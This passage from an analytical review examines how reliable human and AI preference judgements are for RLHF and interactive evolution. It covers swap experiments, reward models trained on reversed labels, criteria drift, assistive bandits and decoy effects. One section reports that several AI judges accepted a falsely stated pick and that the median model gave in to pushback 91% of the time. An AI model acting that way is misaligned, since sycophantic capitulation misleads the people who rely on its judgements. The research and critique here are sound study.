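Missing a swap therefore doesn't prove that the original choice was arbitrary. Someone may have chosen for a good reason and then forgotten which answer they clicked on. The page didn't show the two answers side by side, and people had little reason to suspect that it would misreport their choice. The 69 reasons that fitted the original answer suggest that people often remembered what they had liked about it, even though they didn't object when shown the other one.

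A better test of whether the choices were arbitrary would be to show people the same pairs again later and see how often they picked the same answer. Wu leaves this for future research.

The 91% also doesn't measure how many comparisons in RLHF data are wrong, because annotation software normally records the answer people click on, and nobody swaps it afterwards. Wu's participants agreed with the choices already recorded in the dataset only 56% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Such low agreement could mean that the choices were arbitrary, but people with firm and different tastes would also disagree.

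### Fifteen AI judges

Developers can use AI models instead of people to compare answers, so Wu tested 15 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o-mini. Each model picked the better of two answers and explained why. Wu then replied as if the model had picked the other answer and asked it to elaborate. Nine of the models accepted the switched choice in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six accepted it in 4% to 33%.

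The original pick and explanation were still in the conversation, so a model could catch the error by rereading them. When the models had given a pick without an explanation, four of the 15 became more likely to accept the false statement. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six other models still caught nearly every error.

Wu also pressured the models. This time the reply named their pick correctly but said the other answer was much better and that they should reconsider. The median model gave in 91% of the time, excluding two models that received a faulty version of the test. The models were clearly easy to sway, but giving in to disagreement is different from failing to notice a swap, and it doesn't show that the first pick was arbitrary.

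### What wrong labels do to a reward model

In the third experiment, Wu trained reward models of two sizes on about 161,000 human comparisons after randomly reversing some of the labels, which record the answer someone preferred. With 10% of the labels reversed, the smaller model lost only 0.9 percentage points of accuracy on new comparisons, and with 30% reversed, it lost 4.5. But the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers shrank much faster. Wu estimates that reversing 16% of the labels halved this gap in the smaller model, and reversing 33% halved it in the larger one.

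The Bradley–Terry model helps to explain the difference. Suppose people prefer answer A to answer B with probability $p$, and someone reverses a fraction $s$ of the labels. The share of labels in favour of A is then

$$p' = (1-s)\,p + s\,(1-p) = \tfrac{1}{2} + (1-2s)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

If $p$ is 0.8 and $s$ is 0.3, $p'$ is 0.62. A still wins more often than it loses, so a model that learned these labels perfectly would rank the answers correctly. But the gap between the two answers' scores would fall from $\ln(0.8/0.2) \approx 1.39$ to $\ln(0.62/0.38) \approx 0.49$. An irrelevant feature can more easily put the wrong answer first when the gap is smaller. When Wu reversed half the labels, which removes all the information in them, the smaller model still tended to give longer answers higher scores.

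A non-attitude does less damage than a reversed label because the random answer it produces matches the real preference half the time. Replacing a third of the labels with coin tosses reverses only about a sixth of them. On Wu's figures, about a third of the answers would therefore have to be arbitrary to halve the gap in the smaller model, and about two thirds in the larger one, on top of any arbitrary answers already in the data.

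Wu then tested the models with *best-of-N* selection, which generates several answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. The test used 200 prompts with up to 64 answers each, and a reward model trained on the unaltered labels judged the selected answers. The benefit of selection shrank as the share of reversed labels rose, and at 50% selection was no better than picking an answer at random.

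The scores that the faulty models assigned to the winning answers kept rising as the number of answers increased, much as in over-optimisation. This happens even when the scores are meaningless, because the highest of 64 random numbers is usually higher than the highest of four.

Wu argues that the usual accuracy test wouldn't reveal the problem, which is a fair concern when a small share of the labels is wrong. But when 50% were wrong, selection lost all its benefit and accuracy also fell to chance, so anyone who ran the test would have noticed.

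The damage also depended on which labels Wu reversed. Reversing the 30% of comparisons with the smallest gaps nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left it largely intact. Wu considers this worrying because people are probably least sure about close comparisons. However, someone who can't decide between two answers will pick each about half the time, and Wu's test reversed every close comparison, which is much worse.

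### Testing whether an answer reflects a preference

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should find out whether people's answers are preferences before working out how to combine them. They distinguish four kinds of answer, using examples of ratings out of 100 that one person gave to the same AI reply on different occasions.

| Kind of answer | Example | What to do with it |
|---|---|---|
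| Non-attitude | 10, 50 and 100 for a friendly reply to "Hello" | Leave it out or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | 87 and 54 for a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | Ask in a better way and interpret it cautiously |
| Measurement artefact, such as a misunderstanding of the task | 47 and 1 for a reply that only repeated the question | Fix the task or screen the people doing it |
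| Genuine preference, though possibly an unsettled one | 63 and 85 for a reply that agreed with a political statement | Use it for training |

One suggested way to tell non-attitudes, constructed preferences and careless answers apart is to repeat a question later, reword it, change the order of the options, and compare a person's answers to different questions about the same value. Answers that change over time suggest a non-attitude, answers that depend on the wording suggest a constructed preference, and answers that depend on the order of the options suggest that the person isn't taking much care.

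The simplest version of this repeats 5% to 8% of each person's questions, with at least 20 other questions before each repeat. But someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" would pass all these tests, even if the researchers meant something else. The student who chose the safe bet three times would also pass if a program only gave him the same choices again.

The examples in the table come from PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot replies. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which a person's scores for the same reply differed by at least 15 points. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference.

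The classification depended largely on whether the researchers could think of a plausible reason to prefer one score to another. They couldn't for greetings, so it isn't surprising that they classified every inconsistent rating of a greeting or similar pleasantry as a non-attitude. They also looked only at inconsistent ratings, so these figures don't show how common non-attitudes are in the whole dataset.

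A second dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful various requests to an AI are. Ghafouri and colleagues picked three pairs of requests that they considered equivalent despite different wording. In 17% of 281 cases, a person's ratings of the two requests differed by more than 30 points. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 and a reworded version 0. Differences of more than 30 points occurred in 24% of cases for the reactor pair, but only 5% for a harmless pair about Goldman Sachs executives.

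The researchers also examined whether inconsistent people affect the overall verdict. They sorted the requests into themes, such as privacy and self-harm, and calculated for each person and theme

$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of the person's ratings within the theme}}{\text{average variance of as many of their ratings picked at random}}.$$

A value of 1 means that someone's ratings vary as much within a theme as across unrelated requests. The researchers then simulated panels of five people who voted on whether each request was harmful, with the majority deciding. They report that leaving out the more inconsistent people changed the verdict on 18.6% of requests.

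In their detailed results, 17 verdicts changed when the panels came only from the more consistent half, and 11 changed when they came only from the less consistent half. Verdicts from panels of five can also change by chance, and the results include no comparison with a randomly chosen half.

On average, the more consistent people rated requests 13 points more harmful than the others did. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency makes the overall verdict too permissive. But their measure doesn't distinguish inconsistency from discernment. Asking which household objects people use to injure themselves, in order to avoid the risks, is different from asking for help with self-injury. Someone who considers each request separately may get a higher inconsistency score than someone who gives every request about self-harm a 90. Removing inconsistent people could therefore remove some of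 the most careful ones. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent people would improve a reward model.

### When a preference is stable enough to use

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many RLHF comparisons involve clear differences in quality, and that people probably have stable preferences in those cases. They also agree that a weak preference can be worth learning. If someone picks A over B 75% of the time, one answer gives only about 0.19 bits of information about which candidate they favour, but the majority of five independent answers would match that preference 90% of the time.

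Collecting more answers helps only if the person's leaning depends on the candidates themselves. If A wins 75% of the time because it is always on the right, more answers will only make the program more confident in the wrong conclusion that the person prefers A. A random utility model fits a position bias and a real preference equally well, so the program has to vary the position or wording to tell them apart.

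Most of the evidence for unsettled preferences comes from close calls or from subjects that people had little reason to care about, such as bets with equal average winnings, identical stockings, strangers' faces and policies they had rarely thought about. Ghafouri and colleagues used ratings on a 100-point scale, whereas RLHF usually relies on comparisons. Wu used comparisons, but tested whether people noticed a swap, not whether they would make the same choice again.

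The evidence for stable preferences comes from people with a definite target, such as the coffee tasters and those who had learned what fish-farm fish look like. Ghafouri and colleagues make a plausible point about clear differences in quality, but they don't test it.

A single search can include choices with a settled preference behind them and choices without one. The first generation of shoes may contain boots, sandals and high heels, and someone who wants boots can easily choose. Ten generations later, all the candidates may be boots that differ only in details the person has never thought about. If the program still requires a favourite, the person has to pick at random or find a new reason to prefer one. An "unsure" button, which Ghafouri and colleagues recommend for people who rate AI answers, would let the person report having no preference.

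## Criteria that change while people choose

Suppose someone gives a sofa 5 points out of 10 on Monday and 7 on Friday. They may have judged it by colour both times and given a different number by chance (*random fluctuation*). They may still be judging it by colour but have become more generous (*shifted standard*). Or they may now be judging it by shape instead (*changed criterion*). A program can't determine which of these happened from the two numbers alone.

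Health researchers have the same problem when patients rate their own pain or quality of life. Vanier, Oort and colleagues (2021), in *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes*, describe a patient who rates chronic back pain at 5 out of 10, where 10 is the worst pain imaginable. After suffering the extreme pain of renal colic, the patient rates the same back pain at 3 because the standard has shifted. Another of their examples is closer to a changed criterion: a car crash leaves someone with a permanent disability, and their quality of life now depends more on good relationships than on physical abilities. Both kinds of change can cause a *response shift*, which Vanier and colleagues define as a change in ratings that a change in the thing being measured doesn't fully explain. They exclude random fluctuation because a response shift is systematic.

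### Showing the same candidate twice

One way to separate these explanations is to include a *control*, a candidate the chooser has already judged, without telling them it is a repeat. In the invented example below, a chooser rates new sofas in each of two sessions. Both sessions also include the same two controls, one with a good colour and one with a good shape.

| What happened between the sessions | Control with a good colour | Control with a good shape | Average of the new sofas |
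|---|---|---|---|
| The new sofas got better | 6, then 6 | 4, then 4 | 5, then 6 |
| The chooser became more generous | 6, then 7 | 4, then 5 | 5, then 6 |
| The chooser began to care about shape instead of colour | 6, then 4 | 4, then 6 | 5, then 6 |

The new sofas get the same ratings in every row. Subtracting the average change in the controls leaves a gain of 1 point in the first row and no gain in the second. In the third row the controls' changes cancel out, so the gain is again 1 point, but the new sofas may be better only by the new criterion. Using only the first control in that row would be misleading, because the chooser would seem to have become 2 points stricter and the corrected gain would be 3 points.

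Any of these patterns could also arise by chance, so the program needs many repeats before it can rule out fluctuation.

Comparisons have an advantage over ratings because they don't change when a chooser becomes equally generous towards every candidate. A comparison can still reverse if the chooser's criterion changes or their judgment fluctuates randomly. Random fluctuation alone should produce about as many switches from A to B as from B to A, whereas a changed criterion will usually produce more in one direction.

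### What an evolutionary search can tolerate

People rate candidates relative to others in the same generation, so their standards shift during a search. This does little harm to the breeding if the program only ranks candidates within each generation. It causes problems when a program reuses old scores, for example to keep the best candidate found so far.

People's standards can become stricter or looser as the candidates improve. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* discusses experiments in which people look for targets, such as cancerous cells among normal ones. When targets are rare, people typically become more reluctant to say that they have found one, but Levari and colleagues found that people became more willing to. The direction can depend on whether people learn after each answer if they were right, and someone breeding sofas gets no such feedback.

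A rough calculation shows why random fluctuation did so little harm in the simulations that Takagi cites. Suppose a gene adds half a point to a sofa's rating, while fluctuation has a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If 10 sofas in a generation have the gene and 10 don't, the difference between the two groups' average ratings has a standard error of

$$1.5 \times \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{10} + \tfrac{1}{10}} \approx 0.67.$$

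The group with the gene will therefore have the higher average about 77% of the time. Over ten such generations, the standard error falls to 0.21 and that figure rises to about 99%. (In a real search the gene would spread, so the groups wouldn't stay equal.) Each rating is unreliable, but the errors are equally likely to favour either group.

A changed criterion doesn't average out in this way. If a gene used to add half a point to a candidate's score and now subtracts half a point, the search will select against it just as reliably as it once selected for it. The chooser now wants this, but earlier generations may have eliminated the genes that score well under the new criterion, and only mutation can bring them back. A surrogate model trained on the whole run would do worse. With equal amounts of data from before and after the change, it would estimate that the gene has no effect, although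 the gene had an effect under both criteria.

### Scientists rating the same idea twice

In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) studied how 63 researchers at Duke University, 21 of them faculty members, judged research ideas. Each researcher filled in two surveys, typically about three weeks apart. Each survey contained six AI-generated ideas and the same control, an idea from a published paper in the researcher's field. The control had the same format as the other ideas, and the researchers didn't know it would appear twice. They rated every idea on eight qualities, such as originality and clarity, and gave it an overall score from 0 to 10.

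Their overall scores for the control were only moderately consistent. The researchers measured this with an intraclass correlation, which is 1 if everyone repeats their rating exactly and about 0 if the second rating has nothing to do with the first. It was 0.59, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.35 to 0.76. They estimated that a single rating has a typical random error of 1.585 points. Since a change involves two ratings, the smallest change in one person's score that we can confidently attribute to more than fluctuation is

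$$1.96 \times \sqrt{2} \times 1.585 \approx 4.4 \text{ points},$$

which is nearly half the scale. Some of the separate qualities were even less consistent, with clarity the lowest at 0.28 on a similar measure.

The evidence for a shifted standard is much weaker. The control's overall score rose by an average of 0.44 points, which was not statistically significant (P = 0.121, 95% confidence interval −0.12 to 1.01). When the researchers repeated the analysis with several rules for removing extreme values, the rise ranged from 0.31 to 0.48 points and was significant under only some of the rules. A separate group of 24 people rated seven identical ideas in both surveys, and the scores rose by only 0.13 points, which could easily be chance. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that filling in the survey twice doesn't raise scores by itself. It also gives little reason to think that people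 generally become more generous.

To look for changed criteria, they estimated how much each of the eight qualities contributed to the overall score. Applicability and clarity counted most, and none of the weights changed significantly between the surveys. However, these weights are averages for the whole group, so if some people came to care more about originality and others less, the changes would cancel out.

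Between the two surveys, the researchers tuned an AI evaluator to match the first round of human ratings. The evaluator then chose six ideas for each participant's second survey from the same pool of 100. The new ideas scored 0.29 points higher than the first six, but the control's score rose by 0.44 points. Subtracting each person's change in the control leaves the new ideas 0.16 points below the first six, which is not significantly different from zero.

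On average, nearly three of the six ideas were the same in both surveys, which would make any improvement harder to see. Among ideas that appeared in only one survey, the gain was 0.57 points before the correction and 0.12 after it, which was again not significant.

The data are too weak to support Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that the improvement was temporary and disappeared once they allowed for drift. The confidence interval for the corrected change runs from −0.77 to 0.45, so it includes the original gain of 0.29 as well as zero. The correction also relies on a single control per person, and a single rating is very noisy. The experiment does show that a reported gain of 0.29 means little without a control. Showing some participants a second survey with ideas chosen by the untuned evaluator would have better tested whether tuning helped.

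### Needing criteria to judge, and judging to find criteria

Researchers who study data labeling noticed earlier that people's criteria change. In *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning*, Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues (2014) used the term *concept evolution* for changes in a person's idea of a category, such as spam, while they sort examples into it. These changes make the person's labels inconsistent, which can harm a model trained on them.

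Shankar and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, observed something similar in nine people who build software with language models. The participants' task was to check a model's attempts to pick out well-known people and organisations from 100 tweets. They graded outputs with a thumbs up or down and chose criteria for good outputs. A program called EvalGen then wrote automatic checks for each criterion and kept the ones that agreed best with the grades.

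The participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they worked out many of those criteria by grading. Shankar and colleagues called the resulting changes *criteria drift*. Five of the nine wanted to add a criterion after seeing a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two participants first rejected any output that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to accept those that were mostly proper nouns.

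The term therefore covers both changes to the criteria, such as adding a requirement, and changes in how strictly people apply them, such as relaxing "all" to "most". Other changes filled in a detail the person hadn't considered. One participant saw that the model sometimes copied "#Nike" from a tweet and sometimes wrote "Nike", and had to decide whether "Nike" was acceptable. The participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

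Another participant twice gave an output a bad grade without believing it was bad, to stay consistent with earlier grades. A test that measured only consistency would count this in the participant's favour, although the grades no longer matched their opinion.

Participants had at most 40 minutes for the task, but Shankar and colleagues doubt that the criteria would have settled with more time, because people were adapting them to the outputs, and a new model or prompt would produce different outputs. They compare this to teachers who revise a marking scheme as they discover which mistakes their students make. The study observed only nine people thinking aloud, so it can't show how common such changes are. It also didn't measure how often people would have graded the same output differently by chance.

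### Learning from the outputs or copying them

A later experiment, reported in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2024), compared people's criteria before and after they saw outputs. The participants were five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten people who had used services like theirs. They read a request to an AI model, such as one for weight-loss advice, and wrote criteria for a good answer. They then read three answers and revised their criteria or added new ones.

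Some of the new criteria corrected mistakes in the answers. One dietitian, for example, ruled out the paleo diet and carb cycling after an answer recommended them. Other criteria described something an answer already contained, such as a bulleted list of foods. The dietitians wrote no criteria about whether the text was easy to understand before they read the answers, but an average of 4.2 afterwards. New criteria about asking the user follow-up questions fell from 2.6 to 0.6, though the dietitians hadn't necessarily abandoned the earlier ones.

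Szymanski and colleagues ask whether this is criteria drift or closer to *overfitting*, which in machine learning means fitting the examples at hand so closely that the result doesn't apply to others. The dietitian who had forgotten to exclude a harmful diet seems to have improved the criteria. It is less clear that good dietary advice needs a bulleted list. The experiment can't settle the question because it asked everyone to revise their criteria and had no group that did so without seeing the answers. Some participants might have thought of the same additions anyway.

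A person can also rewrite a criterion without changing their mind. *Aligning Human and LLM Judgments* (2024) describes people who wrote criteria for an AI evaluator and revised them after seeing its verdicts. They often made the criteria more specific, for instance by defining what "inclusive" meant in an email. Some added instructions because they couldn't see how the program was prompting the evaluator. These revisions may only have stated more clearly what the person already wanted.

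Judging more outputs doesn't always improve people's criteria. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people who assessed AI answers over three rounds tended to merge several criteria into a few general impressions. They favoured dense answers with many references, even when the references were of doubtful quality. The task also became simpler during the study, which may partly explain the change.

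### Helping someone who is still learning

If drift is an error, researchers can correct for it by subtracting the change in a control, or by asking people to judge the earlier candidates again by their current standards. Vanier and colleagues describe an early version of the second approach, which came from a 1979 study by Howard and colleagues of a programme meant to make people less dogmatic. Participants rated themselves as more dogmatic afterwards, yet said in interviews that the programme had helped. The researchers suspected that participants' idea of what counted as dogmatic had changed, so they proposed asking people after a programme to rate how they had been before it. These ratings rely on memory, which can be biased by what people expect to have changed. Repeating earlier judgments is easier with sofas because the software can show people the old pictures again.

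But a change may also mean that the chooser has found out what they like. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a robot helping someone organise a desk while the person tries different arrangements to see what works. If the robot assumes that they like whichever arrangement they have used most, it may mistake an experiment for a preference.

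Their model is based on the *multi-armed bandit*, a standard problem in which someone repeatedly chooses among slot machines without knowing how often each one pays out. In the assistive version, the person asks for a machine, but the robot decides which one to play. The person sees the machine and the payout, while the robot sees only the requests and has to infer from them which machines the person has found rewarding.

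If the person already knows which machine is best and only occasionally asks for another by mistake, the robot can play the one they have requested most often, and it will eventually settle on the best machine. Chan and colleagues proved that if the person is still learning which machine is best, a robot following the same rule may never settle on it.

Their proof uses one option of known value and one unknown option, such as two desk arrangements. The person knows that the first works half the time. The second, which they have never tried, would work 80% of the time, so the first attempt at it has a 20% chance of failing. If it fails, someone who always asks for whatever has worked best so far will go back to the first arrangement. Once the robot supplies that arrangement too, the second is never tried again. The person's requests become perfectly consistent, and the robot cannot tell that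 they are based on one unlucky trial.

The robot can avoid this by occasionally making the person try each option, doing so less often over time, and otherwise giving them the option they request most. Eventually the person has enough experience with every option to recognise the best one. This works as long as the person asks most often for the option with the best average result so far.

Chan and colleagues also simulated people who learn in different ways, with four options and 50 rounds. The table shows how much a trained robot changed the total number of payouts, compared with leaving the person alone.

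| How the simulated person chooses | Robot knows how the person learns | Robot assumes the person already knows what they want |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the best option so far, with occasional random choices | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Repeats an option that paid out, otherwise switches | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Takes each option as often as it seems likely to be the best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours options that are promising or still uncertain | +2.43 | +1.28 |
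| Follows a nearly optimal strategy | −0.71 | −1.50 |

In four of the five cases, a robot that wrongly assumed settled preferences was worse than no help. Someone who follows the nearly optimal strategy needs no help, and the small loss that occurred even when the robot's assumption was correct came from its imperfect training.

The person who benefited most had a poor strategy, repeating an option after a payout and switching after a failure. Acting alone, this person never settles on the best option, but each request reveals whether the previous round paid out. A robot that interprets the requests this way can learn almost as well as if it saw the payouts itself. Someone who changes their mind often can therefore be easier to help than someone who learns better but reveals less, provided the helper knows what the changes mean.

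The people in these experiments were simulated, and each option had a fixed chance of paying out, so a person's opinion of an option changed while its value to them stayed the same. If real people construct some preferences while answering, there may be no fixed value to discover, and later choices may be no closer to the truth than earlier ones.

### Which judgements to trust

Szymanski and colleagues want experts to set their criteria before they see any outputs, so that the outputs don't influence the criteria. The bandit suggests that people should try some options first, because they make their earliest choices with the least experience. Both can be reasonable. A dietitian knows which diets are harmful before reading an AI model's answer, and has good reason to keep that standard. Someone arranging a new desk has no comparable knowledge and can only find out what works by trying. People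 choosing in interactive evolution are often more like the person at the desk.

A program could test this by occasionally showing an early favourite next to the latest one. If the chooser prefers the latest one each time, the change is probably more than fluctuation. It could still be a lasting attachment to something that happened to appear on the screen. To check, researchers could give people with the same goal different sets of candidates and see whether their criteria become more alike. None of these studies did so.

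## How the candidates shown limit what can be rewarded

A person who loves green sofas cannot show it if every sofa on the screen is grey. A choice can show preferences only about qualities that differ among the candidates. It also rewards the whole candidate, including traits that the chooser ignored.

### Traits that nobody chose

Suppose a chooser cares only about the colour blue. Of the 16 candidates on the screen, four are blue and eight are round. The chooser picks the four blue ones as parents, and three of them happen to be round. Round shapes now make up 75% of the parents, up from 50% of the candidates, although the chooser ignored shape. If each offspring copies its shape from a randomly chosen parent, about 12 of the next 16 candidates will be round.

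Accidents like this are common. If colour and shape are unrelated, the probabilities are:

| Round shapes among the four blue ones | Probability |
|---|---|
| 2 (roundness stays at 50%) | 43% |
| 1 or 3 (it moves to 25% or 75%) | 49% |
| 0 or 4 (it disappears or takes over) | 8% |

A larger population makes such accidents much smaller. If $n$ parents each have probability $p$ of being round, whatever their colour, the share of round parents has a standard deviation of about

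$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

With $p = 0.5$, the standard deviation is 25 percentage points for four parents but only 8 for 40. If the chooser picked 40 blue shapes out of 160, the chance of the share of round shapes moving as far as 25% or 75% would be less than one in a thousand.

Repeated selection can make the accident permanent. In the second generation every candidate is blue, so the chooser might now pick the four best shades of blue. Their shapes are again a matter of chance, but this time 75% of the candidates are likely to be round. Without mutation, all four parents will eventually have the same shape, and their offspring can inherit no other. This takes 3.7 more generations on average, and the surviving shape is round 75% of the time. After ten generations, there is a 95% chance that only one shape is left. Biologists call this process genetic drift. With 40 parents, losing one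 of the shapes would take about 45 generations on average, and most people would stop before then.

Anyone who looked at the final screen might think the chooser liked round shapes. A surrogate model based on shape alone could lead to the same mistake, because in the first generation the chooser picked three of the eight round candidates and only one of the other eight. A model that also included colour could show that colour explained every pick. But if it were trained only on later generations, in which every candidate was blue and round, it would have no evidence about the effect of either colour or shape. The simplest test is to show a round shape and a square one in the same shade of blue.

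Breeding from a single favourite, as the biomorph program does, is the extreme case, because every trait then comes from one parent.

### When the alternatives disappear

Once no squares are left among the candidates, the chooser can't pick one until a mutation brings it back. If 1% of offspring change shape, a screen of 16 has a 15% chance of including a square. The chooser would also have to like its shade of blue, or the square would disappear again.

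In *Promoting Creative Design in Interactive Evolutionary Computation*, Kowaliw, Dorin and McCormack (2011) tried to keep more possibilities open by reserving one place on the screen. Their program, EvoEco, makes abstract images with small simulated agents that move around a canvas and colour it. The user picks a favourite from 16 images. The program makes 15 of the next 16 by mutating the favourite or crossing it with another image, often one the user has just passed over, so images that weren't chosen can still contribute to the next set.

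EvoEco filled the remaining place in one of three ways, assigned at random to each user. The first added a new random image. The second made 160 mutated images and added the one least like those in the program's memory, which held measurements of 12,000 images. The third measured the creativity of 16 possible images by making ten mutated offspring from each. It added the image whose offspring most often had combinations of colour and brightness missing from the memory, so an image could be added even if it was ordinary itself.

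The researchers received 96 usable responses, many from people with some involvement in electronic art. Ratings ran from 1 (best) to 5 (worst).

| What filled the reserved place | People | Creativity of the images offered | Novelty of the images offered | Felt able to control quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random image | 30 | 2.77 | 2.72 | 31% |
| Most different image | 25 | 3.13 | 3.43 | 40% |
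| Image with the most creative offspring | 41 | 2.23 | 2.42 | 55% |

The creativity measure did significantly better than the search for different images on ratings of both creativity and novelty. Its advantage over random images is much less certain. In that comparison, the P value was 0.08 for creativity and 0.41 for novelty, and none of the survey's six ratings had a P value below the usual threshold of 0.05. People rarely picked the images that the measure added, so any benefit probably came through crossover.

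Kowaliw and colleagues think the search for different images did badly because it worked against the user. Someone who has spent several generations moving towards dark, tangled patterns may not want the program to keep adding images that look as different as possible from those patterns. Users could return to an earlier favourite by clicking on it in a panel beside the main images, but they rarely did. The researchers suspect this was partly because the panel was separate.

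### Variety close to the last choice

A later system, described in *Controllable Exploration of a Design Space via Interactive Quality Diversity* (Sfikas, Liapis and Yannakakis, 2023), looked for varied floor plans for a flat near the user's most recent pick. It used quality-diversity search, which keeps the best candidate of each kind, whereas novelty search rewards candidates only for being different. The program sorted floor plans into a 64-by-64 grid by how compact the rooms were and how close the walls came to meeting at right angles, and it kept the best plan found so far in each cell.

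The user saw four plans from a window of 9 by 9 cells and picked one. The program centred the window on the chosen plan, then selected parents from inside the window 10,000 times and bred new plans from them. A new plan could go into any cell in the grid if that cell was empty or held a worse plan. The program then showed four more plans from the window. The researchers compared six ways of selecting the four plans, and taking them from the window's corners gave the most variety.

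A test with 12 simulated users compared the system with a search that ignored the user's picks. After ten picks, the guided search had found plans that suited the user better on average in all 12 cases. Its single most suitable plan was also significantly better in nine cases and worse in one. However, the unguided search had filled more of the grid in every case, so guiding the search still reduced variety overall.

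Four of the simulated users changed their criterion after five picks. One switched from wanting compact rooms to wanting the opposite. After five more picks, the guided search was only approaching the results of the unguided one, because the window first had to move back across the grid. It eventually overtook the unguided search, though this could take about 25 picks in all. Another user switched from compact rooms to right angles. The window didn't have to move back for this, and after five more picks the guided search matched the unguided one or did slightly better.

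The simulated users cared only about the two qualities that defined the grid. A real person might care most about how much morning light reaches the kitchen. The program would then keep plans with varied wall angles, but the plans with a bright kitchen could disappear by accident, like the square shapes. Someone has to decide before the search starts which differences to preserve, which is hard if the chooser's criteria are vague.

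### Four answers with the same values

Language models can produce an enormous number of different answers, but these may not differ in ways people care about. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, give the example of someone who tells a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would like an answer that draws on their faith, and others would prefer a secular one. If every answer shown is secular, people's choices can't reveal which kind they prefer.

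The researchers surveyed nationally representative samples totalling 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests, such as requests for travel recommendations or help with writing, and picked the best of four answers to each. Most of the requests concerned one of two scales that political scientists use to compare values around the world. The first runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones based on reason and social change. The second runs from "survival" values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which emphasise individual autonomy. Two answers represented opposite ends of the scale, the third was balanced, and the fourth was the ordinary answer from a Llama model.

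People's choices varied widely within every country, but when 21 language models answered the same requests in English, nearly all their answers leaned towards secular and self-expression values. Only 41% of people had average scores at least as secular and as self-expressive as the models' lowest scores.

The 41% figure is probably rough. The main analysis left out cases where people picked the ordinary Llama answer, which may make people and models look further apart than they are. Each person's score also depends on only a few choices. If seven of the requests concerned a particular scale, someone who chose at random among the three scored answers could easily average anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8 out of 1. Some of the variation among people may therefore be chance, especially if they had no firm preference.

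A model's candidate answers often express similar values. When Zhang and colleagues had models generate four answers separately, at least one of the four expressed traditional values in only 15% of cases, and at least one expressed survival values in 30%. Making the models' choice of words more random didn't reliably help, because a model can express the same values in many different words. The researchers then asked for all four answers at once and told the model to make them "represent diverse values", without saying which. This raised the figures to 60% for traditional values and 53% for survival values.

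A rough calculation shows how much difference this makes. If every separately generated answer had the same chance of being traditional, that chance would have to be about 4% for one to appear in 15% of sets of four:

$$1 - (1 - 0.04)^4 \approx 0.15.$$

Someone would then need to read about 23 separately generated answers, instead of four varied ones, to have a 60% chance of seeing a traditional answer.

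### What varied answers recovered

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a model could learn different values from the two kinds of candidates. They prepared three sets of answers to requests from PRISM, the collection of chatbot ratings described earlier. The first set contained answers that a single Llama model generated separately, the second contained PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and the third contained answers that the same Llama model generated together, with instructions to vary them. To simulate a person who always chose by a given value, an AI judge then picked the answer that best fitted that value.

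The researchers used these picks to train two Llama models in several ways, then asked the same judge to compare each trained model's answers with the original model's. Models trained on separately generated answers won only about half the time, so they had learned almost nothing about the value, while those trained on the varied answers won about 70% to 90% of the time. Answers from one model instructed to vary them were much more useful for training than answers from 21 models without that instruction.

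The varied answers even helped the models learn secular and self-expression values, which their ordinary answers already favoured. If all the candidates are secular, someone who wants a secular answer has to choose by something else, such as style or detail. Their choices then don't show that they prefer secular answers, even if that is their main criterion.

Using one judge to make the choices and grade the results was reasonable for this comparison, since its mistakes affected all three sets of answers. But the results don't show that people with traditional values would be happier with the trained models. On 120 comparisons that the researchers had labelled by hand, the judge matched their labels 86% of the time for traditional and secular values, and 78% for survival and self-expression.

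The researchers collected a new dataset, Community Alignment, with about 233,000 comparisons by 3,603 people. In the first round of each conversation, people chose among three varied answers and one ordinary answer. The varied answers should make differences in values easier to detect, but detecting disagreements mainly about length or humour would require a different instruction.

### How a bad candidate can help a good one

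The candidates shown can change which one people prefer, as well as limit what a choice can reveal. Suppose one six-pack of beer costs 80 cents less than a second but scores 20 points lower for quality. A third costs the same as the first but scores 10 points lower than it. Hardly anyone would buy the third, because the first is better at the same price. Yet adding the third can make people more likely to choose the first over the second.

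This is the *decoy effect*, or attraction effect. In *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, Huber, Payne and Puto (1982) tested it on 153 students who chose among cars, beers, restaurants and other products. In a comparison of separate groups, adding a decoy raised one car's share from 44% to 66%. The effect was much weaker when 93 of the students repeated the task two weeks later without the decoys. The products the decoys were meant to help had a share of 56% with decoys and 53% without. Huber and colleagues suspected that many students had simply repeated their earlier choices.

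The students may have used the decoy to judge differences in quality, since a gap of 20 points can seem smaller next to a gap of 30. The decoy is also easy to compare with the cheaper beer, which is the better of the two.

Luce's rule can't explain the decoy's effect because it implies independence of irrelevant alternatives, and random utility models with stable values don't allow a new candidate to make an existing one more popular. A surrogate model that used Luce's rule would estimate the car's utility as 0.24 below its rival's without the decoy ($\ln(0.44/0.56)$) and 0.66 above it with the decoy ($\ln(0.66/0.34)$). The model couldn't distinguish this shift from a change in the car itself.

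### Decoys in pictures and shops

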